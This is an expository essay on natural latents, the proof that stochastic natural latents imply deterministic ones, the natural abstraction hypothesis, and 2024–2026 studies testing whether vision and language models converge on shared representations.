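Natural latents don't always exist. In the noisy line example, let the two parts be the bit sent and the bit received. All four combinations are possible, so only a constant can be recovered with certainty from either bit alone, and conditioning on a constant doesn't make the bits independent. If the line never flipped a bit, the bit sent would be a natural latent.

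### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Most useful natural latents are only approximate. For example, a coin's unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, is an approximate natural latent over two batches of 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because either batch gives a good estimate of the bias but not its exact value. A batch with 620 heads gives an estimate of about 62%, with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points.

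The approximate theorem measures errors in bits. The mediation error is the information the parts still share once the latent is known, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty left about the latent after seeing one part. If these errors are small, knowing Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a cruder quantity, the median of the first batch, which indicates whether most of its flips were heads. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the median is about 0.058 bits, where one bit would mean complete ignorance. Tracking the errors through the proof gives an upper bound of about the same size on the uncertainty that remains when the coin's bias is known. The actual uncertainty in that case is about 0.04 bits, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't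 mediate between the batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, we would expect about 900 in the second, but we couldn't predict that from knowing only that most flips were heads.

The coin's bias isn't strictly a function of either batch of flips, because no batch can determine its hundredth decimal place. Wentworth and Lorell have also used a looser definition, under which a latent is redundant if seeing the second part adds little information about it once we have seen the first. For the coin, going from 1,000 flips to 2,000 makes the estimate about 1.4 times as precise, a gain of about half a bit. They call latents that meet the looser definition stochastic and those that meet the stricter one deterministic.

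Only deterministic latents give a clean guarantee of translation, so extending that guarantee to stochastic latents depended on the conjecture that an approximate stochastic latent always comes with a comparably good deterministic one. In the coin example, the deterministic latent might be the bias rounded to the nearest few per cent. The 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof, but one of its steps was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples in which the error introduced by one step had no upper limit.

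In August 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture with the help of language models and checked the proof with the program Lean. For any two observed parts with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most $C$ times that of any stochastic latent. The first proof gave $C = 1771$, and later proofs reduced this to 96. Examples show that $C$ can't be lower than about 1.95. Another machine-checked proof covers any number of parts, with a bound that depends on the number of parts.

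With $C = 96$, the result is useful only when the errors are tiny. In the coin example, the errors of the stochastic latent add up to about one bit, so the bound is 96 bits. But the two batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so a constant latent would do far better than the bound requires. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to construct the deterministic latent.

### Applying the theorem to real agents

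The theorem's most hopeful feature for the diamond maximizer is that Alice and Bob have to agree only about the two parts. If we cut a stone in half, the old and new physics may predict the same hardness and refraction of light for both halves, even if they disagree about radioactivity. If the kind of material can be recovered from either half and makes the halves independent, any latent in the new model that explains how the halves are related must contain that information. Concepts tied to observations that both theories predict equally well should therefore survive the change of theory.

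Translation is harder when an AI system predicts better than people do, because someone must first find parts of the world about which the system and people make the same predictions. The approximate theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but still assumes identical predictions.

The agents must also divide their observations in the same way, because the choice of division affects which natural latents exist. Two batches of 1,000 coin flips each give a good estimate of the bias, but a single flip reveals very little about it. The web version of *Natural Latents* gives a similar example with 1,000 rolls of a biased die. The error bound grows with the number of parts, so it is poor when each roll is a separate part and much better when the rolls are split into two halves of 500. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can find a suitable division, but they don't say how.

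A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't require the translation to be simple. Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, so he could just store a photograph of half the stone. "Diamond" is then a function of his latent, but the function itself has to recognise diamonds. The carry probe that adds the digits itself has the same weakness. The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information, but it doesn't guarantee that Bob has worked it out or uses it.

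Finding a natural latent in a neural network takes further work because the theorem concerns the variables of a probability model, and a network provides only activations. Researchers could look for evidence of redundancy by testing whether a candidate feature takes the same value in two passages about the same object. To test mediation, they would need to know how the passages depend on each other, and nobody has an exact probability model of text.

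### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind in the same environment will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, including many that people use. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it shows only what follows if an agent uses a natural latent. *Natural Latents* gives two informal reasons to expect agents to use them. A natural latent contains the least information of any latent that mediates between the parts, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information should tend to compute it. It also contains the most information that can be recovered from every part, so a system that has to cope with missing inputs should tend to track it.

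Nate Soares, who had worked on a similar idea at MIRI, is sympathetic to the hope behind the hypothesis. The energy of a gas stays useful for prediction after the details are lost. If concepts such as "window" were similar, even a superintelligence would have reason to use them.

But Soares argued that Wentworth's earlier theorems didn't support this. One held only for infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. Another assumed that a small summary of the data exists, when the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. The 2025 theorem answers the first objection, since it works for two variables and allows for error. It only partly answers the second, because it describes when exact natural latents exist but not why the world should contain many useful ones.

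Soares also expects that any definition of abstraction loose enough to include the concept of a window will include a great many others, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals will largely determine which ones it uses. Wentworth answers such doubts by arguing that some summaries, such as those for a gas, depend on the world and not on the observer. His argument is persuasive for gases, but ordinary objects keep more of their details. Researchers have to test whether different minds would still settle on the same few concepts.

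### Do networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite one such test as evidence that different networks largely converge on common representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and compared which items each model placed close together.

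Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to it in model A and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. The overlap across $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 10$, the overlap rose as language models became more capable, but it was still low in absolute terms. In a later replication with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score was 0.135, so the two models shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

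Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can look more similar than they are. Some similarity measures give higher scores to activations with more entries, even if the activations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and found a threshold $\tau$ that the shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

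$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items at once. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement.

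Even this agreement may be coarse, because with only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on larger collections, so the fall isn't just because the test got harder. The overlap between vision and language models was stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

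Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. It had levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued on two older measures of language ability. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. On another set of images, the agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which mainly reflects broad differences. It was only 51–58% on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances.

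*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the idea that convergence is only local. The study connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. Distances matched much less closely between models. When the study gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed, so that a 10% difference counted for about 0.39 of a perfect match, only 35% of the original score remained, compared with 39% for nearest neighbours.

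The spanning tree may be a less global measure than it appears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this overlap had no clear trend with model size.

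Shi and colleagues also question the earlier rebuttals. They show that calibrating the best match among all layers can remove or even reverse a trend in CKA. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language model, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They attribute the fall in overlap on larger collections at least partly to the test measuring finer distinctions. This explanation supports the view that image and text models share coarse structure, but it makes the fall weaker evidence against agreement at any fixed level of detail.

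The disagreement is therefore partly about what should count as convergence. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on every neighbour, but they can agree on every neighbour and still differ on distances. Shi and colleagues proved that in one simple setting, two learners with different training objectives will, given enough data, agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. Experiments confirmed the main predictions in the simple models, but several of them failed in larger trained networks.

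None of these measures compares variables directly. Rotating a network's activations leaves all the distances and neighbours unchanged, so two networks could match perfectly without storing any variable along the same direction. With a perfect match, researchers could still find the rotation and use it to translate directions from one network to the other, but an overlap of 1.35 neighbours in ten is far too small for that.

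Models could also converge because they learned from the same human habits, since people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure doesn't establish what the structure represents. Two networks might both have a state that responds to horses and to cows on dark nights, and their agreement wouldn't show which of the two the state represents. Coarse agreement might be enough for the diamond maximizer to tell a diamond from a duck, but telling diamond from cut glass requires a much finer distinction.
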